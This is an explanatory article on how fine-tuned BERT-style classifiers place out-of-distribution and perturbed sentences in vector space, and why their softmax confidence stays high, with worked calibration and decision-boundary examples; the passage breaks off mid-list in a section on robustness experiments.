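# How fine-tuned language models represent out-of-distribution sentences, and what this says about their confidence

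## Sentence vectors, unfamiliar inputs and confidence

A fine-tuned language model is a neural network trained first on a large body of unlabelled text and then on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The network converts a new sentence into a sentence vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the whole input. It then uses the vector to compute a probability for each label, and the highest probability is the model's confidence. A good model is usually right on sentences like those in its training data, and its confidence is usually high. Its confidence often stays high on other inputs (a restaurant review, a review full of typing errors, a string of words in alphabetical order), whether or not this is justified. Researchers have therefore asked whether the geometry of the vectors, meaning how far a vector moves when the sentence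 is edited and where it ends up, can indicate when high confidence is unjustified.

Models of this kind are small by present standards, but they are still used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a self-published guide for practitioners, puts them first among five families of fast decision models, for uses such as spam filtering and safety checks. Roitman estimates that specialised models respond in roughly 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large generative model.

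### From a sentence to a probability

The sentence "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise" is plainly negative. It comes from SST-2, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the design that most of the models discussed here follow. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000, and puts a special token, [CLS], in front. Each token starts as a vector that depends only on the token itself, its position and which of up to two input sentences it belongs to. Twelve layers (in the smaller version of BERT) then each update every token's vector, using information from all the tokens before and after it. By the last layer, the vector for "enhance" reflects the "won't" that came earlier. [CLS] doesn't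 stand for a word, and its last-layer vector, 768 numbers long, serves as the sentence vector. The part of the model that computes these vectors is called the encoder.

RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that many of the experiments use, has no [CLS] token and uses its beginning-of-sentence token instead, according to *DefSent* (2021). Some researchers prefer to average the last-layer vectors of all the tokens, which is called mean pooling. Two studies that report on "the sentence vector" may therefore have measured different things.

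A small final part, the classifier head, turns the vector into one score per class. In the BERT design it consists of a row of weights for each class. The model multiplies each number in the sentence vector by the corresponding weight and adds up the products, so that class *k* with weights $w_k$ gets the score $z_k = w_k \cdot v$ for a sentence vector $v$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

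$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores are 3.9 for negative and −3.9 for positive, the exponentials are about 49.4 and 0.02, and the probability of "negative" is 99.96%. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) reports this probability for the by-the-numbers sentence from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2. The scores here are illustrative. With two classes, only the gap between them matters, so 10.0 and 2.2 would give the same probability. The gap depends on the vector's distance from the decision boundary, the set of points where the top two classes tie. Because softmax probabilities always add up to one and the model has no "neither" label, it must divide all of its probability between "negative" and "positive".

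Fine-tuning adjusts the head's weights and every parameter of the encoder together to raise the probability of the correct labels, so it also changes the sentence vectors. Devlin and his co-authors warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence before fine-tuning.

The same arrangement serves the other tasks that come up in this literature, with a different number of rows in the head:

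- Sentiment classification: does the text express a positive or a negative opinion?
- Topic classification: which of a fixed list of subjects is the text about?
- Paraphrase detection: do two sentences mean the same thing?
- Natural language inference (NLI): does one sentence, the premise, entail another, the hypothesis, or contradict it, or neither?

In the tasks with two sentences, BERT and RoBERTa take both as a single sequence, and one vector represents the pair.

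### In-distribution and out-of-distribution text

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For the sentiment model, an SST-2 sentence held back from training is in-distribution.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, which are statistically independent of it. OOD text can differ from the training data in either kind. In the running example, "by-the-numbers" and "won't do much" are semantic features, and the clipped style of a newspaper critic is a background feature. A book review by a similar critic would be background shift, because the subject changes while the words of praise and blame stay roughly the same. "The next film in the franchise opens in May" would be semantic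 shift for the same model, because it is neutral, a class missing from the training labels. The division is less clear in real text. If critics mostly mention franchises to complain about them, for example, "franchise" is itself evidence of a bad review. The two shifts also often occur together, and the paper classifies each pair of datasets by whichever is more prominent.

A model may still get an OOD input right, since "OOD" only describes where the input came from. In the same paper, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2 was 93.8% accurate on SST-2, 92.0% on the longer film reviews of the IMDB dataset and 94.4% on Yelp's reviews of businesses. A model fine-tuned on SNLI, an NLI dataset, was 90.1% accurate on SNLI but 67.5% on RTE, another NLI dataset, which draws on different texts and uses two labels instead of three.

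All of these are natural OOD texts, which somebody wrote for some other purpose. The alternative is to make unfamiliar text by perturbation, which means applying an editing rule to existing sentences. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists character edits, word substitutions and paraphrases among the common kinds. These edits are normally meant to preserve meaning, so that the original label still holds, but Gupta and his co-authors deliberately used edits that destroy meaning. The versions below show what both kinds of edit do to the running sentence; the last two are theirs.

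| Edit | Result | Does "negative" still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchsie. | Yes |
| Synonym swap | A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to improve the franchise. | Yes |
| Alphabetical sorting | a by-the-numbers do effort enhance franchise much n't that the to wo. | No |
| Deletion of the least important half of the tokens | a–n won do to franchise. | No |

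Li and colleagues treat a perturbed sentence as OOD because the edited sentences, as a group, follow their own distribution, close around the original. That is reasonable for the group but can mislead when applied to a single sentence. A critic could easily have written the synonym swap in the table, and it could have been in SST-2 from the start. The alphabetical version is very unlikely to have appeared there. The typo falls somewhere between, depending on how carefully somebody proofread the training data. So "perturbed" and "OOD" overlap but don't mean the same thing, and an experiment on synonym swaps is weak evidence about how a model behaves on text very different from its training data.

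### Confidence and calibration

A confidence of 0.8 ought to mean something. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard reading: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A model that meets this condition at every level of confidence is perfectly calibrated. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its share of the *n* predictions:

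$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose the sentiment model labels ten sentences. Its confidence is 1.00, 0.98, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.91 on five of them, and 0.69, 0.67, 0.65, 0.63 and 0.61 on the other five. The 1.00 is the rounded confidence for the by-the-numbers sentence. The model labels four of the five sentences in each group correctly.

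| Group | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five high-confidence predictions | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 too high |
| Five low-confidence predictions | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 too low |

The ECE is half of 0.15 plus half of 0.15, which is 0.15. The model is overconfident on the high group, where its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident on the low group. It is neither over all ten predictions, because average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80. The ECE would therefore have been zero if all ten had been in a single group.

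*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes several defects of ECE, including that sensitivity to grouping. Another is that a model can have a low ECE without being useful. If seven of ten pictures show cats, a program that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero.

For fine-tuned language models, overconfidence is the common case even on familiar text. These are the results of Gupta and colleagues for RoBERTa on the ordinary validation sets of five datasets, with the difference worked out:

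| Dataset | Task | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 94.04 | 99.75 | 5.7 |
| SNLI | NLI | 90.87 | 98.38 | 7.5 |
| QQP | Paraphrase | 90.70 | 98.89 | 8.2 |
| MRPC | Paraphrase | 89.46 | 98.40 | 8.9 |
| MNLI | NLI | 87.31 | 98.27 | 11.0 |

The ECE reported for MNLI is also 0.11, the same as the overall difference between confidence and accuracy. The two figures agree only when hardly any group of predictions is underconfident, so nearly all of the miscalibration here is overconfidence.

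Overconfidence and underconfidence are properties of a set of predictions. A single wrong answer at 0.99 doesn't show that a model is overconfident, since a perfectly calibrated model gets about one in a hundred such answers wrong. Likewise, the correct prediction at 99.96% for the by-the-numbers sentence doesn't show that such high confidence was warranted. A single prediction can show how much an edit changed the confidence. Judging whether that confidence is warranted requires many human labels for the same item, so that the model's probabilities can be compared with the distribution of labels. Pavlovic describes this stricter kind of calibration, but few datasets have enough annotations for it.

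Low confidence can also be used to flag inputs that are probably out-of-distribution. The usual measure of how well this works is AUROC, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) interprets as the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, the SST-2 model's confidence distinguished Yelp reviews from SST-2 sentences with an AUROC of 57.5%, which means that a random Yelp review had lower confidence than a random SST-2 sentence only slightly more often than chance. Detection and calibration are different goals, though. The model classified 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, so low confidence on them would have helped detection but been a calibration error.

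### Inputs for which no label is right

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, which can't be measured without correct answers. If sorting the running sentence alphabetically destroyed its meaning, the sorted version has no correct answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore propose that when nothing in the input favours any of the *N* classes, confidence should be near 1/*N*, which is 50% for two-class sentiment and 33% for three-way NLI. Anything higher counts as overconfidence, even on a single input. Their RoBERTa model labelled the sorted sentence negative with 99.92% confidence and the remnant "a–n won do to franchise" negative with 99.96%.

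The premise is open to doubt because the sorted version still contains "by-the-numbers", and a reader might guess the verdict from that alone. Crowd workers judged 94% of sorted sentences incomprehensible, compared with 86% of those with deleted tokens and 8% of untouched ones. When they had to guess the sentiment of edited sentences anyway, reconstructing them as best they could, they scored 49%, compared with 83% on untouched ones. The 49% covers all the kinds of edit, some much harsher than sorting, so it does not establish that people do no better than chance on sorted reviews in particular. The 1/*N* benchmark works well for meaning-destroying edits in general, but it may be slightly too strict for the mildest of them.

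Well-written text can also be out-of-distribution. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect paraphrases among Quora questions, then ran it on Wikipedia passages, to which the task does not apply. The model's average confidence on these passages rose to nearly 100% after three rounds of training, higher than on the Quora questions.

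### Measuring how far a vector moves

The displacement caused by an edit is the vector of the edited sentence minus the vector of the original. Researchers most often summarise the move with cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If sentence vectors had only two numbers, the by-the-numbers sentence might sit at (3, 4). If a typo moves it to (4, 3), the product $u \cdot v$ is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 0.96 and the cosine distance is 0.04. A vector at right angles to the original, such as (−4, 3), is at distance 1, and the exact opposite, (−3, −4), is at distance 2, the maximum. If an edit instead moves the sentence to (6, 8), the vector travels 5 units, more than three times as far as with the typo, but the cosine distance is zero because the direction is unchanged.

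In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) did much to popularize comparing sentences this way by training encoders to give sentences with similar meanings vectors at small angles. They also tested BERT without that training, on seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The rank correlation between cosine similarity and the human ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement, averaged 29 for [CLS] vectors and 55 for token averages. Averages of GloVe vectors, an older kind in which each word has the same vector in every context, scored 61, and the base-size BERT encoder with their training scored 75. How well the angle between two sentence vectors reflects similarity in meaning therefore depends on how the vectors were trained, and cosine distance also has separate defects as a measure.

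## How a classifier turns a vector's position into a confidence

Cosine distance compares two sentence vectors, but the classifier head takes one vector at a time, and its confidence depends only on where that vector lies relative to the boundaries between the classes. For the simplest kind of head, a few lines of algebra give the exact relation between position and confidence.

### From score differences to distances

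Roitman writes the simple head as softmax(*Wh* + *b*). Here *h* is the sentence vector, the matrix *W* contains the rows of class weights $w_k$, and *b* adds a constant, the bias, to each class's score. Subtracting the score of class *j* from the score of class *i* gives

$$z_i - z_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h + (b_i - b_j)$$

The two classes tie where this difference is zero. The points where that happens form a hyperplane, which is a straight line if the vectors have two numbers, a flat plane if they have three, and the equivalent flat surface if they have 768. The vector $w_i - w_j$ is the normal of the hyperplane, meaning that it points at right angles to it. The shortest way from *h* to the hyperplane runs along the normal, and its length is

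$$d_{ij} = \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert}$$

So the size of the score difference equals the distance to the hyperplane times the length of the normal.

With three or more classes, part of the hyperplane where *i* and *j* tie does not belong to the decision boundary, because some third class outscores them both there. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, prove that the formula is still exact for the hyperplane nearest to the vector, because the shortest path to it crosses no other hyperplane. For each remaining class, the formula may underestimate, but never overestimates, how far the vector must move to change the prediction to that class.

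Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_i}$ turns the confidence in the predicted class *i* into a function of these distances:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-(z_i - z_j)}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-d_{ij}\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert}}$$

With two classes the sum has a single term, and boundary distance alone fixes the confidence:

| Score difference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
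| Confidence | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |

The curve flattens quickly. The by-the-numbers sentence, with its confidence of 99.96%, has a score difference of about 7.8. An edit that moves its vector halfway to the boundary cuts the difference to 3.9 but lowers the confidence only to 98%. The vector has to move about 72% of the way to the boundary before the confidence drops to 90%. An experimenter who records only confidences could easily conclude that an edit did nothing, even though it moved the vector a long way.

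A vector can also move a long way without changing the confidence. In a two-class model with 768-number vectors, only movement along the normal matters, and movement in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it has no effect. A displacement in a random direction would typically have only about 1/28 of its length (1/√768) along the normal. Edits to real sentences don't necessarily move vectors at random, though, and fine-tuning may well make the normal a direction in which sentences differ a lot. For three-way NLI, two directions matter instead of one.

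### Bounds for three or more classes

With more than two classes, the distance to the nearest boundary no longer determines the confidence, because the other classes take some of the probability too. It does limit it. Let δ be the boundary distance, *N* the number of classes, and $\rho_{\min}$ and $\rho_{\max}$ the lengths of the shortest and longest normals. The predicted class leads every other class by at least $\delta\rho_{\min}$, and it leads the class across the nearest boundary by at most $\delta\rho_{\max}$. Therefore

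$$\frac{1}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-\delta\rho_{\min}}} \;\le\; p_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta\rho_{\max}}}$$

With two classes, the lower and upper bounds are equal. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, states the same upper bound as Theorem 4.5 and the same lower bound as a corollary of Theorem 4.4. Theorem 4.4 itself is a stronger claim because it replaces $\rho_{\min}$ with the length of the normal at the nearest boundary, which usually gives a higher guaranteed confidence.

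That stronger claim is false in general. Its proof assumes that the class across the nearest boundary also has the second-highest score, which Yousefzadeh later notes is not always true. Suppose three classes have the weights (0, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, −1), with no biases, and the vector is (1, 2). The scores are 0, −4 and −2, so the model predicts the first class. The boundary with the second class is nearest, at distance 1. The boundary with the third class is at distance 2, but the third class scores higher than the second because its boundary has a shorter normal vector. Theorem 4.4 would guarantee a confidence of at least 0.965, but the actual confidence is 0.867. The corollary's lower bound of 0.576 is correct but loose.

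The error matters little when the normals have similar lengths. In a ten-class image classifier that Yousefzadeh examined, the shortest normal was 0.876 and the longest 0.969. With these lengths, the bounds on confidence are 0.61 and 0.95 at a boundary distance of 3, and 0.90 and 0.99 at a distance of 5. Most of the remaining spread comes from the other eight classes, whose scores may be just below the runner-up's or far below it.

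Since these bounds hold everywhere, low confidence is possible only near a boundary. Yousefzadeh concludes that a vector can be far from all the training vectors and still be certain to receive high confidence. In the same image model, the region enclosed by the training vectors was about 10 units across, and the box of possible vectors was about 110. The problem exists even if real inputs don't fill the box, because the head's confidence depends on a vector's distance from the boundaries, not its distance from the training data.

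The size of the low-confidence region depends on how those boundaries are laid out. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports an experiment with a small image network and three classes of handwritten digits, using pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. The researchers froze the last layer's weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network around them. Accuracy on the digits was around 99.5% under every arrangement, but confidence separated digits from clothing well only when the researchers let the weights train normally or fixed them in the theoretically best arrangement, which leaves the largest low-confidence region. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore treat unfamiliar inputs quite differently because their boundaries are in different places.

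In NLI, which has three classes, a vector on the boundary between two of them can have a confidence anywhere from 33% to 50%. The confidence is 33% only where all three classes tie, and this is the value Gupta and colleagues use as their benchmark for meaningless input.

### A two-class example

In a two-dimensional example with normal (2, 0) and no bias, the score difference is twice the vector's first number, and the boundary is the vertical axis. An original sentence at (2, 2) is 2 units from the boundary and has a score difference of 4, so its confidence is 0.982. The table shows how several moves of this vector change the confidence.

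| Move | New vector | Score difference | Confidence | Cosine distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 45° away from the boundary | (2.83, 0) | 5.66 | 0.997 | 0.293 |
| Turn 45° onto the boundary | (0, 2.83) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.293 |
| Slide along the boundary | (2, 6) | 4 | 0.982 | 0.106 |
| Turn 90° across the boundary | (−2, 2) | −4 | 0.982, for the other class | 1 |
| Double the length | (4, 4) | 8 | 0.9997 | 0 |
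| Cut the length to a quarter | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.731 | 0 |

The two 45° turns have the same cosine distance, yet one makes the model more confident and the other leaves it undecided. Sliding the vector to (2, 6) doesn't change the confidence, although the cosine distance is clearly above zero. Shortening the vector lowers the confidence a lot, with a cosine distance of zero. So even in this simple case, the change in confidence can't be calculated from the cosine distance alone. Cosine distance and change in confidence may still be correlated across real sentences, if edits tend to move vectors in particular ways, but that would have to be measured.

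Cosine distance also depends on where the origin is, a weakness that *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (Demirel, Fumero and Locatello, 2024) points out for angles in general. If we add (10, 10) to every vector in the example and give the score difference a bias of −20 to compensate, every boundary distance and confidence stays the same. But the slide along the boundary now runs from (12, 12) to (12, 16), and its cosine distance falls from 0.106 to 0.010. The paper avoids this dependence by measuring angles from the average of the in-distribution vectors.

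With a bias, shortening a vector can also change its predicted class. Without one, the boundary passes through the origin, so shortening a vector brings it closer to the boundary but never takes it across. A bias of −2 on the score difference moves the boundary in the original example to where the first number is 1. Cutting (2, 2) to a quarter of its length, (0.5, 0.5), then puts it on the other side and changes the predicted class, even though the cosine distance between the two vectors is zero.

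### Five patterns of movement

These cases suggest five patterns to look for when an edit moves a sentence vector:

- It moves along the boundary, and the confidence stays the same. With more than two classes, this requires keeping the score differences from all the other classes constant, not just from the nearest one.
- It moves towards the boundary, and the confidence falls, slowly at first if the vector began far away.
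- It moves across the boundary. The predicted class changes, and the confidence in the new class can be as high as it was in the old.
- It moves deeper into the region of its class, and the confidence rises.
- It changes length while keeping its direction. This usually also takes it closer to a boundary or further away, but it deserves a separate entry because cosine distance misses it completely.

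The patterns determine what happens to the confidence, but whether the new confidence is too high or too low depends on what the edit did to the meaning. Suppose a typo and an alphabetical sort both leave the vector of the by-the-numbers sentence at the same point, where the head gives a confidence of 0.982. The head can't give the two versions different confidences, because their vectors are the same. That confidence is justified for the version with the typo if the model gets about 98% of sentences with typos right, but it is far too high for the sorted version if sorting destroyed the meaning.

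| Movement | If the original label still holds | If no label applies |
|---|---|---|
| Along the boundary | Confidence remains about as justified as before | Overconfident, if confidence was high to begin with |
| Towards the boundary | Underconfident, if the predictions stay mostly correct | Confidence becomes more appropriate |
| Across the boundary | A correct prediction becomes an error, possibly a confident one | Overconfident again once the vector is well past the boundary |
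| Deeper into the class region | Overconfident, if accuracy doesn't rise as well | More overconfident |
| Change of length | Depends on the resulting distance from the boundary | Depends on the resulting distance from the boundary |

The middle column describes sets of sentences, because calibration is always a property of a set. Some edits belong in neither column. For example, changing "won't" to "will" in the running sentence reverses the correct verdict, so a good model should move the vector across the boundary. A small displacement is therefore desirable for a typo, wrong for an edit that reverses the meaning, and likely to cause overconfidence when an edit leaves only a meaningless string of words.

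### Near-certainty far from the training data

The derivation so far takes the sentence vector as given. For ReLU networks, a large family of networks, we can start from the input instead and prove that confidence must approach 100% far from the training data. These networks alternate weighted sums with the rectified linear unit, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 as almost any input is scaled up. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input *x* by a growing factor α moves it outward along a straight line. It can't re-enter a region it has left,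 because a convex region that contains two points on a line contains everything between them. Since there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually stay in one. From then on, every score difference is a constant plus a multiple of α. If the difference is 0.3α − 1, for example, it is 2 at α = 10 and 8 at α = 30, and in a two-class model the confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.9997. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear function in a region, and it allows exceptions for a negligible set of inputs, such as those for which two classes tie for the fastest-growing score.

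Hein and colleagues also tried this on trained image classifiers, multiplying images of random noise by larger and larger factors until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). Training a network to be uncertain about noise raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 45.3, but the network still became nearly certain. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't prevent this, because the differences between scores still grow without limit.

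High confidence far from the training data depends on how the network computes its scores, as well as on the softmax. In a radial basis function network, each score is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Hein and colleagues prove that far from the data all these scores approach zero, so the confidence approaches its minimum, 1/*N*.

Scaling an entire input is a rather artificial way to leave the training distribution. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) show that, under similar conditions on the network, the same result holds when only one feature is scaled, such as one laboratory value in a patient's record. They also show that averaging several ReLU networks doesn't solve the problem. As the feature grows, uncertainty measures based on the networks' average or disagreement approach fixed values. These values don't necessarily indicate high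 confidence, but they can't be used to tell whether one input is much stranger than another. The exception is an input that moves parallel to a decision boundary, where the score difference stays constant.

These theorems don't apply directly to BERT. They require inputs that can grow without limit, but the starting vectors of BERT's tokens are fixed, so a sentence can't be scaled up. BERT also uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and Ulmer and Cinà leave both GELU and discrete inputs as open problems.

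BERT also differs in applying layer normalisation, or layer norm, to every token's vector within each layer. Layer norm rescales the numbers in the vector so that their average is 0 and their variance is 1, then multiplies and shifts each of them by amounts learned in training. Before the learned adjustment, every 768-number vector has the same length, about 27.7. The length of the [CLS] vector that leaves the encoder is therefore bounded, and so are the scores that a linear head computes from it.

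Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a broader result for the theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks, trained to predict numbers until convergence. A single layer norm anywhere in such a network keeps the expected output bounded for every input, whereas without one, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. In their experiments with small ReLU networks, a network without a layer norm continued its last trend in a straight line beyond the training data, while networks with one levelled off. The guarantee depends on how the network is trained. They also show that, even with a layer norm, some weights fit the training data as well as possible and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

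Bounded scores are only slightly reassuring, because a score difference of 7.8 is enough for 99.96% confidence, and any realistic bound could be well above that.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, provide evidence that models tend to make more cautious predictions on unfamiliar inputs. They trained models on eight datasets, one of which was text (Amazon reviews, classified by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT). As test inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data, the predictions tended to approach the single prediction that would have worked best without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each label its frequency in the training data, which is 50–50 for a balanced sentiment dataset.

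Kang and colleagues attribute this to a change in the vectors' length. In image models, vectors in the later layers became shorter as the inputs became stranger, which left the network's constant terms to determine the output. Cutting the vector to a quarter of its length in the two-class example above similarly lowered the confidence from 0.982 to 0.731. They measured this mechanism in image networks, not in DistilBERT. Because layer norm limits vector length, we cannot safely assume the same cause there. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the model.

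The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues show what happens as an input moves along a line to infinity, while Kang and colleagues report what tended to happen with rotated digits, noisy photographs and reviews from a different source, all of which stay within the ordinary range of inputs. Text is much closer to the second case, so the theorems about ReLU networks don't sufficiently explain overconfidence in fine-tuned language models.

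### Heads with an extra layer

Many BERT-type classifiers have a slightly larger head than the one in the derivation. *Detecting mental disorder on social media* (2024) gives the formula for a model of this kind, a version of BERT for tweets:

$$g = \tanh(W_p h + b_p), \qquad z = W_l\, g + b_l$$

The head first passes the [CLS] vector *h* through a dense layer, which forms a new vector of the same size from weighted sums of the numbers in *h*. It then applies tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. The last linear layer computes the scores from the result. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) attributes the tanh to the original BERT implementation but leaves it out of its own classifiers, so one can't assume either design.

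With the extra layer, the derivation holds only for *g*. The boundary is flat in the space of *g* but generally curved in the space of the [CLS] vectors *h*, so dividing a score difference by the length of the normal does not give the distance from *h* to the boundary.

The tanh also caps the score difference between two classes. Each number in *g* is at most 1 in size, so the difference, apart from the bias, can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the normal. That cap may be very high. If the normal had 768 numbers, each 0.05 in size, the cap would be 38.4, and a difference of about a fifth of that is enough for a confidence of 99.96%.

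The tanh has a more noticeable effect on how the confidence changes when the vector moves. It suppresses the effect of lengthening the vector much more than the effect of shortening it. If the two-class example has a tanh before the last layer and, for simplicity, a dense layer that leaves the vector unchanged, then (2, 2) becomes (0.964, 0.964), and its confidence is 0.873 instead of 0.982. Doubling the original vector raises the confidence only to 0.881, almost its maximum, while quartering it still lowers the confidence substantially, to 0.716.

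The tanh also changes cosine distances. Moving along the boundary from (2, 2) to (2, 6) gives a cosine distance of 0.106 before the tanh and about 0.0002 after it, because tanh maps both 2 and 6 close to 1. Two researchers could therefore report very different displacements for the same edit to the same sentence if one measures the [CLS] vector and the other measures the input to the last layer.

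## Experiments that perturb the text and record the confidence

The simplest way to test a model on perturbed text is to edit a sentence, run both versions through the model, and compare the labels and confidences. This requires no access to the model's vectors. Gupta and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on RoBERTa models fine-tuned for sentiment, paraphrase detection and NLI. They designed their edits to make the text too meaningless to classify.

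### Edits that destroy the meaning

The experiment used nine edits. Four rearrange words, by sorting them alphabetically, reversing them, shuffling them until no two neighbours remain together, or, for sentence pairs, replacing one sentence with a sorted copy of the other. Another four first estimate how much each token contributes to the model's output. They then delete the least important half, overwrite that half with an important token or with random ones, or replace one sentence of a pair with a single important token from the other. The ninth produces garbled text full of phrases typical of one label, using an older kind of machine translation system that the researchers trained on examples of that label alone.

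Crowd workers, by a majority vote of three, judged most of the resulting texts incomprehensible, from 80% for the translation system to 100% for the two edits that repeat or copy a single token. The models' outputs mostly stayed the same. In the table, "same label" means the label the model had given the original, the last column averages over all the edits, and all figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Same label after shuffling | Same label after deletion | Chance | Confidence on originals | Confidence on edited text |
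|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 79.4 | 69.4 | 33.3 | 98.27 | 94.63 |
| SNLI | 81.1 | 72.7 | 33.3 | 98.38 | 92.46 |
| QQP | 88.4 | 80.4 | 50.0 | 98.89 | 98.78 |
| MRPC | 80.4 | 76.7 | 50.0 | 98.40 | 97.77 |
| SST-2 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 99.75 | 99.13 |

The deletion results are less surprising than they look, because the edit removes the tokens that matter least to the output. This is close to the edit one would choose to keep the prediction unchanged. Shuffling has no such bias, although it does keep every word. Replacing half the tokens with random ones did change many predictions, reducing agreement on MRPC to 56.6%, not far above chance.

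Confidence barely changed. On MNLI it fell by less than 4 points, far short of the 65-point drop needed to reach the 1/*N* benchmark for meaningless input.

That benchmark may be too strict for alphabetically sorted text, which evidently still contained evidence for the original labels that the MNLI model could use. Sorting changed 20.9% of the model's predictions. The model had been right on 87.3% of the originals, so even if every change spoiled a correct answer, it still gave the original label at least 66% of the time. Crowd workers who tried to label edited NLI examples managed 35% across all nine edits, compared with 77% on the originals. But the model's confidence averaged about 95% on the sorted examples, which would be too high even under a looser benchmark unless sorting had considerably improved its accuracy. The model is therefore almost certainly overconfident on sorted text,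 whether no label applies or the original label still does.

Other models behave this way too. Across eleven models on MNLI, including two older recurrent networks that read words in sequence, average agreement over the edits ranged from 67.1% to 75.8%. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa kept slightly more of their predictions than the small ones. The researchers attribute the behaviour to models learning to rely on words that happen to go with a label in the training data. To support this, they trained a model only on shuffled SST-2 sentences, and it scored 92.0% on ordinary ones, compared with 94.0% for a model trained normally.

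### Why calibration did not help

Gupta and colleagues tested on MNLI whether three standard corrections for overconfidence on ordinary text also reduce overconfidence on meaningless text, as they should if the second is just an extension of the first. Label smoothing trains the model towards softened labels, focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already gets right, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant after training. They reduced the ECE on ordinary text from 0.11 to 0.06, 0.05 and 0.09 respectively, but agreement after the word-order edits was still between 80% and 82%, compared with 82% without any correction.

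The result of this test was guaranteed for temperature scaling, because dividing every score by the same positive constant never changes which score is highest and so can't change agreement. A more informative test is whether the corrected confidence can separate meaningless text from ordinary text. The researchers applied temperature scaling, chose a confidence threshold on separate data, and rejected everything below it. This caught 58% of the meaningless inputs on MNLI but only 29% on QQP. Temperature scaling can do little to improve this separation either, because in a two-class model it doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence.

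Training the models on meaningless text did work. The researchers added an "invalid" class to each task and gave edited training examples that label. The models then recognised between 95% and nearly 100% of the meaningless test inputs, and accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 1.9 points. Training the models to be uncertain among the original classes on edited examples, a form of entropy regularisation, also helped. The detection rates come from the same nine edits used in training, so they are weak evidence of how well the models detect other kinds of nonsense, although the researchers report that training on one edit can help with others.

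### Edits that lower confidence

Other edits do make models less certain. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, tested models that answer a question by selecting a span of words from a paragraph. They changed the paragraph in one of three ways, always leaving the answer itself intact:

- They replaced 25% of the characters with Unicode characters that look identical to a human reader.
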